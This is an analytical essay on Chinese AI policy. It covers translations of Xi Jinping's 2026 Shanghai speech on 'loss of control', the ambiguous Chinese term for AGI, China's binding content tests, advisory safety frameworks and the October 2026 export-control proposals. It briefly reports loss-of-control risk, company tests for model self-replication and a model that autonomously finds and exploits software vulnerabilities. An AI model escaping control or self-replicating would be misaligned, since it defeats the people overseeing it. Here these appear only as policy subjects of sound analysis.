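The difference between the two January texts weakens any argument based on what a readout leaves out. Toner is right about what the April 2025 readout omits, but Xi may have been more specific in the room, as he was in January. She allows for this when she writes that the leaders avoided the newer issues at least in front of outsiders, and perhaps also in their own thinking.

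### The Shanghai speech in two languages

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, addressing both foreign governments and some of his own most senior officials. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general also spoke, and delegates came from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Cai Qi, who chairs the Party's internet commission, and Ding also attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

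Early in the speech, Xi said that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each reshaped how people live and work. This supports Chan's view that China's leaders see AI as a general technology of the same kind. Xi also called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and gave no date by which AI might gain any particular ability.

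Then he put four questions to humanity, and the first fits less well with electricity. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asks how to get along with thinking machines. The Chinese is slightly different, as it is in several other places:

| Chinese | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them? | How to get along with thinking machines? |
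| 内生和衍生风险 | Risks that arise within AI and risks that derive from it | Inherent and secondary risks |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | Always under human control | Always under human control |
| 发展和安全并重 | Equal weight on development and *anquan* | Great emphasis on safety and security in AI development |
| 越是一日千里……防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | Constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control |

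In the official English translation of Xi's question, thinking machines already exist. The Chinese original and Sinocism's more literal translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), use "begin" to think, which could describe something under way or still to come. The academic Zhu Konglin took it as under way in an interview with People's Daily (2026). He said that models and agents already draft plans, make preliminary medical assessments and produce results whose logic people cannot fully predict. He concluded from Xi's question that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Xi did not explain what he meant by thinking, and his rhetorical question is a poor basis for a forecast.

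The phrase about "inherent and secondary" risks is more technical. The first word, *neisheng* (内生), means arising from within, and the second, *yansheng* (衍生), means following from something else. The conference's Chair's Statement, published alongside the speech, uses the same two words when it calls for stronger built-in safety in AI agents and for action on the risks that derive from their use. Xi probably had a similar distinction in mind. A model that behaves unpredictably because of how it was trained would be an inherent risk, while job losses from its widespread use would be a secondary one.

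The two versions agree on human control. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. In the same sentence, he asked for protection against people abusing AI or using it maliciously. He then criticised, in the same short paragraph, countries that stretch the concept of national security and place their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

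The official translators made China sound more cautious than Xi did in Chinese. He said that the country gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. The translators left out the equal weighting and wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which an English reader could easily take as a sign that safety comes first. Xi then said he wanted AI to be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, an image closer to the Chinese policy.

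Xi used the term *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, once, near the end. In Chinese, he argued that the faster AI advances, the more urgent safeguards against loss of control become. The official English version mentions the safeguards but makes their link to speed less clear. Xi did not specify who or what might get out of control. AI systems are the most natural reading, since the sentence is about AI technology, but he described no scenario in which a system deceives its developers or resists a shutdown.

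The Foreign Ministry's summary includes the line about human control but omits the one about losing control. The government had released the full text, so it was not suppressing the phrase, and someone probably cut it for length. But anyone who read only the summary would have missed the words that foreign specialists found most interesting.

Xi also said that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI. He said this under the heading of respect between civilisations, so he was probably asking for AI that respects different countries' cultures. AI safety researchers might instead hear a reference to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

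### Why Xi spoke of losing control

In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*) in connection with AI. She sees the word, and the separation of risks inside AI from risks that derive from it, as signs that he may be increasingly worried about systems that behave unpredictably. But she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers use the term. "Controllable" is an old word in Chinese AI policy and has meant political control, protection against hackers and a preference for domestic technology.

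Arcesati finds a wider idea of human control in an essay that *Qiushi* published just before the speech under the pen name Wen Ping. Its title means "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", and Xi's call in the speech for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" closely matches it. (Arcesati dates the essay to the day before the speech; the journal's website gives 15 July, two days before the speech.)

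Wen Ping worries that people will stop using their own judgement and submit to algorithms, and that work will shrink to labelling data and optimising processes. He sees a "deeper danger" that AI will decide who receives information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge how it works. He wants legislation, ethical review from research to use, clear responsibility for companies and better public understanding of AI. He supports his case with Marx, Confucius and the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi* who uses his knife so well that skill and tool become one.

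This fear is about human dignity and power, and it does not require AI to become a rival to humanity. Wen Ping argues against people who put AI on a pedestal. However complex a model becomes, he writes, it remains an extension of human intellect. An author who expected superintelligence soon would be unlikely to write that. The essay that *Qiushi* published in November warns of an "intelligence explosion", which is much closer to the fears of Western safety researchers. The journal published both ideas, which is a reason not to treat either as Xi's own opinion.

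Wen Ping says little about who would exercise human control. In China, Party and state officials write the kind of rules he asks for. His complaint about algorithms that the public cannot question might also apply to a government's algorithms, but his remedies apply mainly to companies and developers. The leadership can sincerely want people to control machines and also assume that the Party will do the controlling. Chongqing's binding targets for the content of AI models show how this assumption works in practice.

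Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the shift more by China's position in the world. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China needs to show that it takes shared concerns seriously if it wants to lead. One audience Beijing might want to convince, she writes, is the group of more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who called for international "red lines" on AI in 2025. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

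The setting supports her view. China was signing up members for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese company Moonshot had timed the release of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. In the Chair's Statement, the hosts also urged the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and put guardrails on their models, so the Chinese government had to sound responsible itself.

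But a wish to impress foreigners cannot explain everything, because Xi had already spoken of technology out of control at a closed Politburo meeting in January, and the readout that foreigners could see at the time did not contain the phrase. He made his remark about the double-edged sword to Chinese scientists. The drafters of the January speech may have had the summer's conference in mind, but a simpler explanation is that officials had been discussing the danger among themselves. Lu's point about the frontier may also explain those discussions, since a government has more reason to worry about what a model might do when its own companies are building the most capable ones.

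By 2026 the leadership seems to have accepted loss of control as a risk officials should prepare for. The record does not show whether Xi has in mind an AI that pursues its own goals, a cyberattack that spreads too fast to stop, or a society that has handed too many decisions to software, or how likely he thinks any of these are. The strongest sign that he expects the problem to grow is his sentence on loss of control, which links the speed of AI to the need for safeguards.

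Kendra Schaefer of Trivium focuses more on what officials will do than on what Xi believes. She expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She also notes that Xi again supported open-source AI, despite speculation that rising costs and risks would force Chinese companies to abandon it. Open-source models bring China international influence, but nobody can recall them once they are released. If Xi was worried about losing control, he was not yet worried enough to give up that influence.

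### How leaders' words work inside the system

Officials have to act on leaders' words, whether or not those words are candid. In May 2025 Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the readout of the April study session on its required reading list for all staff and students. It was third of twelve items, after accounts of Xi's visit to Shanghai and his speech to model workers. Ministries use the readouts more directly. According to ChinaTalk, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session on blockchain in its 2021 policy on the technology.

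Phrases also move from bureaucratic documents into leaders' speeches. Wagner and Zhou point out that Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 had already described mechanisms similar to the monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi called for that April. He used the same formula in January 2026 and again in Shanghai. Someone in the bureaucracy probably supplied it, and later drafters copied it because Xi had already approved it. The repetition therefore shows that the policy is firmly established, but not that Xi thought about the danger separately each time.

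An idea's meaning can change as it passes from experts to leaders. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traces Xi's April 2025 description of AI as an international public good to a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists in Venice. ChinaTalk calls the influence plausible but notes that the scientists meant AI safety, which protects everyone, while Xi meant the benefits of AI, which China could share with its partners.

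What Xi says about AI also depends on the occasion. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, four months after Shanghai, he told business leaders that many large AI models had emerged and that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving cars and drones. That speech, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (Xi, 2026), presents AI as a way to turn innovation into growth. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged their wide application, and neither passage includes a warning.

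Xi had presumably not stopped worrying about AI's dangers between July and November. APEC is a trade forum, and he wanted investment and open markets. The same caution applies to the Shanghai speech, because the organisers had put AI governance in the meeting's title and a speech that left out the dangers would have seemed strange. The closed speech of 30 January therefore deserves more weight than its single phrase about technology out of control might suggest. Xi had no foreign audience to reassure, and the subject was how to build new industries, so he could have left the danger out.

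## The Chinese term for AGI

Xi did not mention AGI in Shanghai, but the Chinese phrase for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), appears in several of the most authoritative policy texts of the past decade. Whether those texts amount to a promise of AGI depends on how one translates the phrase.

*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* describes something that works everywhere or for many purposes, such as a currency, a standard spare part or a common language, so "general-purpose AI" is the more literal translation. It suggests software that can write, translate and code, unlike a program that only recognises faces, and Chinese companies already sell plenty of it. "Artificial general intelligence" suggests a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The choice of translation can therefore affect whether a ministry seems to be supporting an existing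 industry or trying to build AGI, and perhaps planning to make most office workers unnecessary.

The history of the phrase favours reading it as AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, consider the question settled. The team finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

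Many Chinese scientists use *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean AGI. For example, *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" as the English equivalent. But the industry press also uses the phrase for things that already exist. China Electronics News (2024) said the AI industry had entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, used sales figures for large language models to describe the *tongyong rengong zhineng* industry. Neither use makes much sense if the phrase means a machine that can do almost everything people can.

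Chinese scholars have noticed the problem. Yan Hongxiu writes that *tong* can mean either that an AI system isn't confined to a single field or that it resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou finds that technical writers don't define the phrase consistently or agree on how to measure progress towards it. Hannas and Chang are probably right about most scientific papers, but an official text needs to be read in its own context.

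### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo

The three most important official uses are these:

| Text | Chinese | Word for word | As AGI | As general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | data-driven, general-use AI, mathematical models and theory | Mathematical models and theory of data-driven AGI | Mathematical models and theory of data-driven general-purpose AI |
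| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | must, take seriously, general-use AI, development | Take the development of AGI seriously | Take the development of general-purpose AI seriously |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore, general-use AI, development, path | Explore paths to AGI | Explore how to develop general-purpose AI |

In 2017 the State Council used the phrase once, at the end of a list of topics for basic research on "big-data intelligence". The council was asking for mathematics, and nothing in the list compares machines with people. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks "general-purpose AI" is the safe translation here, although she reads the 2026 plan differently. Even if the phrase is translated as "artificial general intelligence", asking for theory is very different from setting a goal of building AGI.

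The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless cites this line as proof that AGI was a core research target from the start. Its other proof is the State Council's call for AI with a strong ability to "generalise", but in machine learning this ordinarily means performing well on new data, which even a narrow system such as a spam filter must do. Its article later claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 never used the Chinese phrase, although it had already quoted the phrase from the plan.

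The phrase next appeared at a high level in April 2023, in the readout of a Politburo meeting. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time a Politburo readout had promoted it. The meeting was a regular one on the economy, not a study session, where members hear expert lectures. In the readout, the sentence containing the phrase comes straight after one about electric vehicles, charging points and power grids.

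The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), uses the term "artificial general intelligence". This is the best argument for reading the sentence as a reference to AGI, because China's state news agency chose the term for foreign readers. But the translators were not especially careful. They turned the Politburo's request that officials take the prevention of risks seriously into "remaining on high alert against risks". Foreign journalists added to the confusion. SCMP's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* explained AGI as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies", which is far less than most definitions require. The headline of ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* credited the remark to Xi, but the readout attributes it only to the meeting.

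Chinese readers also disagreed about what the Politburo meant. On the day of the meeting, the broker Zheshang Securities told investors that the phrase referred to machines that think like people and, like people, can do many kinds of work. It then recommended investing in smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, quoted the Politburo and defined the phrase as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation. This definition doesn't compare AI with people, and ChatGPT arguably already met it.

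*People's Daily* returned to the subject in June with a commentary calling for more effort to realize the technology's potential. Its examples, according to Nurmamat's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, were office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. People were already using AI in all of these fields. The Politburo met five months after ChatGPT appeared, and its members may only have wanted China to have similar systems. If so, "AGI" overstates what they were asking for, and "general-purpose AI" doesn't convey how new and alarming ChatGPT seemed at the time.

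### What cities and institutes fund

Beijing's city government responded within weeks, with measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* and a plan for partnerships with industry. In Heide's summary, most of the support was for training large models. The city would pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, apparently with priority for large-model teams. It would also look for more computing power in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine founding members of a "data partnership" would help supply training data, and the city would explore opening up some of its own. It also wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models, and researchers to work on aligning AI with human intentions.

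Any company building a chatbot could use this help, whether or not it believed in AGI. But officials also wanted to support alternatives to large models. According to Jamestown, the measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied AI and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese phrase differs by only a few characters from the line that appeared in the national plan three years later.

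Other local governments used the label for different purposes. In December 2023 Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with large data centres, hosted a contest in "general AI" applications for more than 120 companies and opened a centre to bring the technology into industry. Anhui held its contest the same month as part of a three-year "general AI" action plan. Shanghai's 2025 programme was closer to research, and listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of the field.

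The clearest case of state support for AGI in the stronger sense is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, known as BIGAI. It opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision specialist who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu wants to build agents that have the core abilities of the human mind, learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, and have values of their own.

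The institute's brochure lists the results of this support. Peking and Tsinghua universities have run special classes in general AI since 2021, and in 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a national key laboratory in the field. The education ministry backs a joint training programme. In 2024 BIGAI presented "Tong Tong", an AI agent in the form of a little girl, as the world's first "general intelligent person". The name repeats the *tong* of *tongyong*. Beijing's city government mentioned the agent in its annual work report. "General-purpose AI" would be a strange description of this project, so at least some officials have knowingly supported an attempt to build something like a human mind.

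The situation in Wuhan is less clear. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe two state-backed efforts that they regard as routes to AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. An institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, followed in 2022. It is building a "social simulator", a virtual society in which officials could test policies and monitor population flows.

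According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers expect these systems to grow more intelligent as they learn from the life of a whole city, and eventually to become AGI. The developers may well believe this, but officials in Wuhan could support both projects simply because they want more productive factories and closer supervision of the population. Hannas and colleagues also see national backing for the simulator in a 2025 funding guide for AGI research from China's natural science foundation, but the passage they quote describes such simulations in general.

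### The line in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the phrase entered a five-year plan, in the section on models. The sentence containing it begins with a list of research areas that includes embodied AI and "swarm intelligence", meaning many systems working together, and ends with the twelve characters in the table. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*, 通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop in parallel.

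Qian bases her case for reading the term as AGI mainly on the contrast between these sentences. The drafters had a separate term for today's general-purpose models and used it immediately afterwards, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* presumably means something else. She adds that the plan's list of technologies closely matches how leading Chinese scientists had been describing the path to AGI. If the drafters took the list from those scientists, they may also have adopted their goal of AGI.

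The contrast shows that the drafters were thinking of something beyond today's large models. It doesn't show that they imagined a machine equal to people, since *tongyong* could mean "not limited to one task" in both sentences. The grammar is also ambiguous. English translations usually have paths "toward" AGI, but the Chinese has no word for "toward", so the drafters could have meant a path leading to AGI or the course that general-purpose AI should take as it develops.

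In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI". She thinks the Chinese phrase describes a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence. She also notes that the premier's 2026 work report, published at the same time, doesn't contain the phrase. In her view, the goal was worth including in a five-year plan but was not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Paul Triolo, also in the forum, translates the phrase as AGI, but lists it among many things the government wants to promote.

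*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* accepts that both translations are possible and finds the verb more revealing. "Exploring pathways" sets no date and favours no particular method. It is also much weaker than the verbs used elsewhere in the plan, such as "seize" for AI applications in industry. Beijing's city government used almost the same words in 2023 for research on alternatives to large models, but it described its support for large models in much more detail. The national drafters may have borrowed the wording, and they gave it a similarly modest place.

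"Explore paths to AGI" seems to me the better translation, though not by much. Embodied AI and swarm intelligence are still experimental, and the sentence reads more naturally as a list of research directions with a distant goal than as advice on improving existing products. Qian does not conclude that the leadership expects AGI soon. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. She also argues that the Chinese scientists who want AGI mostly expect it to come from machines that learn in the physical world, which would take longer than the American route of having AI write better AI. So even if Chinese leaders have adopted the term, they may expect AGI later than Silicon Valley does.

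Close reading can rule out some bad translations. For example, Jamestown treats a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the phrase it quotes from the readout is *tongyong da moxing*, or general-purpose large models, which the 2026 plan lists separately from AGI. Close reading can't show what Xi or anyone else in the Politburo had in mind when they approved the plan. They might have pictured a humanoid robot, a better chatbot or a machine cleverer than any scientist. The plan also covers subjects as varied as pig farming and high-rise buildings, so they may not have thought about what the term meant.

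### Safety, security and control

*Anquan* (安全), another common word in Chinese AI policy, is also hard to translate because it means both safety and security, and translators usually have to choose one. A Party statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2023) calls for protecting "national security" and ensuring the "safety" of AI in the same sentence, where the Chinese word for both is *anquan*. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), which covers the April 2025 study session, says Xi wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. "Beneficial, secure and fair" would be an equally correct translation, but it would sound less like the language of AI safety research.

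*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but doesn't specify who controls what. In the Chinese readout of the same session, Xi asks for a system of basic AI hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). *Zizhu* means independent or self-reliant, and the sentence is about chips and basic software, so he wanted technology that no foreign government could cut off. Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum, reads the same phrase in the 2026 plan as a call for AI inputs that don't depend on the United States. The backers of the Wuhan platform used the same words for the kind of AI they wanted it to support. Hannas and colleagues translate the whole phrase as "autonomously controllable AGI", which English readers could take to mean an AI that controls itself. "AGI under China's own control" would be closer, though "AGI" may not be the right word there either.

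Officials sometimes say explicitly who should control AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* quotes the industry minister as saying in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". But in its general requirements for AI Plus, the State Council asked only that AI be *anquan kekong* (安全可控), without specifying the danger or who should be in control. A regulator worried about runaway AI could cite that phrase to support stricter testing, and another official could cite it to support replacing American chips.

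## Rules, safety bodies and labour policy

China's AI rules show what officials fear more exactly than its slogans do, because a regulator who wants to test a model has to specify what it must not do, while a policy document can call for "safe and controllable" AI without naming a danger. Companies also spend money to comply with the rules, and the government accepts slower releases even though it wants the industry to lead the world. But many documents that outsiders describe as Chinese AI regulation are not binding. The binding rules mostly concern what AI systems produce for the public, and nearly everything about AI escaping human control appears in the nonbinding documents.

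### Registration and content tests

The most important binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register its model and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). It has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights, is fair in business, and is transparent and reliable.

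The CAC, which led the drafting, made the need for an assessment depend on influence over the public, not on a model's capability. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a far more powerful model and use it internally for months without being covered. If officials had mainly feared losing control of AI, they would probably have started by regulating laboratories, since a dangerous system could do harm before it is offered to the public.

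In practice, a company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs further tests and passes the application to Beijing. The tests usually follow GB/T 45654, a national standard from April 2025 that covers 31 risks in content, discrimination, commercial conduct, individual rights and reliability. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that wants approval has little reason to use another.

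An earlier version, from February 2024, required companies to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers in a sample had to be acceptable. Companies needed another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of them. A third set contained questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of these, which stopped nervous companies from blocking whole subjects. Companies could not train on a data source if more than 5% of its material was illegal or harmful.

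Chongqing's two binding targets, for acceptable outputs and unlawful training data, use the same percentages as a national test for companies. The city seems to have turned that test into an obligation for its own officials.

Zhang and colleagues see the standard as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. The standard does show that regulators can set numerical thresholds and make companies meet them. But the thresholds measure how often a model produces forbidden material, so a model could meet all of them and still be extremely good at breaking into computer networks.

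### Labels, networks and companions

Regulators have since added rules for other harms, including labelling rules aimed mainly at fraud, impersonation and rumours. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible or audible labels on AI-made content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content they suspect is AI-made.

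In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring, assessing and supervising AI risks, and to endorse the use of AI in cyber defence. A law ranks above the CAC's measures, but the new language mostly describes what the state will do and sets no standard for developers to meet, so it matters more as a legal basis for later rules. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* expects the legislature to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws and finds no sign that a comprehensive AI law is close.

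The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover products such as virtual companions that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that companies remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It also proposed to ban companies from designing products to create dependence or replace human contact. The draft repeated the usual bans on politically dangerous content, but most of its new duties protected users, especially children and old people. Four months before the draft, the State Council had listed digital companions among the services that AI Plus should promote, so the regulator was restricting a product the government wanted to grow.

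### What the advisory documents ask

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official document on more extreme dangers. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency response team published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later. The Framework divides risks into those inherent in AI, those from its applications and those to society. It covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, the loss of human control, and the misuse of open-source models. The second version adds "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle.

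The Framework also proposes grading risks by a system's use, its scale and its level of intelligence. The third criterion treats a more capable system as potentially more dangerous, which the 2023 measures do not. The Framework has no legal force, but TC260 used it as the basis for a draft plan of future standards. Companies may eventually have to meet some of those standards, just as they now follow GB/T 45654.

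The main advisory and planning documents differ in how directly they address the gravest risks:

| Document | Loss of control | Biological and cyber misuse | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | A named risk; preventing it is a principle in the second version | Both named | Nothing |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Only "artificial intelligence security" in general | No detail about AI | Officials must monitor and prepare |
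| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Not among its examples of risk | Not among its examples of risk | Officials must build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Company safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Signatories promise alignment checks | The 2025 version covers "abuse" in frontier fields | Voluntary promises |

Zhang and colleagues attach great importance to the emergency plan because it lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, by which they mean events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The plan shows that officials expect some AI incidents to need a government response. But it also lists network data security, and "artificial intelligence security" could cover anything from a wave of deepfake fraud to an AI-designed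 disease. A single entry in a long list is little evidence of which of these officials had in mind.

TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, are also advisory but more practical. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in models, into ten types and four levels of severity. They also recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

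The Five-Year Plan is politically binding on officials, but the only concrete AI risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. General language is sensible in a document that has to last five years, as the newsletter says, but the three examples the drafters chose were all familiar problems that already had rules.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI, notes that the association's leaders include the prominent scientists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all of whom have warned about the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but the association's members had presented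 it in Paris that February. It is a network of existing institutions and has no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

The association can bring companies together. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release, try to make them misbehave, and check that they were aligned with their developers' intentions. Five more companies signed an updated version at a session the association convened in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell what the company would have done if a model had failed.

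The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A company whose model crossed a red line might have to restrict that model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require both policies of this kind and tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that the rules did not yet require either in mid-2026.

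Because the Chinese documents name so many risks, they can look very similar to American ones. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded every passage about a risk or a method of governance in 44 government and company documents from the two countries. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations to see how each country explains AI to its own people, which makes their result more useful than a comparison of diplomatic statements.

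But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the first Framework, and used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. They relied on discussion between coders and did not formally measure how often the coders agreed. Above all, two governments can list the same risks but put their effort into different ones.

### Claude Mythos and the export catalogue

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. Chinese officials now had to consider a dangerous capability that a foreign rival already had and a Chinese company might soon reproduce.

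The foreign threat seems to have worried them first. Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, called the arrangement an "exclusive AI club". In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) argues that China needs independent technology to protect its security, and that it can use the episode to show that its system governs AI better. He says almost nothing about what China should do if one of its own companies builds such a model. Li was writing for foreign readers, but officials reportedly shared his concern. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays a Reuters report from July, says they feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software and target Chinese interests.

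According to the same report, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had spent the previous month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The limits might have covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. One source said officials had also suggested punishing the theft or leaking of AI systems under national security law. In June, the United States had barred foreigners from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, so Beijing may have been responding to those restrictions as much as to the technology.

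Chinese companies kept releasing powerful models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* saw no sign of close scrutiny in either case, and thought the government did not monitor new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities. But Chinese developers talk informally with regulators, and the Ministry of State Security takes part in some model testing, so scrutiny could have happened without outsiders seeing it. The newsletter's staff disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos. One put the chance of a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, at 65%. Another thought the state would most likely keep the model secret.

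In October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in biomedicine and solar power, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (Announcement No. 48 of 2026). The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed bans and 17 licensing requirements among the AI entries. It says these are only a draft, but that since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way.

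Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed bans, which cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people discover vulnerabilities, the skill that made Mythos famous, would need a licence. A ministry spokesperson gave safety as the reason, warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire such tools and threaten China and humanity as a whole, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

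Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of the biggest or most successful models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- **Training:** at least 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as the largest known Chinese training runs.
- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Four Chinese models had reached this by October, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
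- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten for overall performance, worldwide use, training efficiency, safety or another measure.

A model could therefore need a licence for being one of the ten safest in the world. The size and training tests are rough guides to capability, but the ranking test makes more sense for identifying valuable Chinese technology. ChinaTalk adds that the catalogue has mostly served to protect technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give China leverage over other countries.

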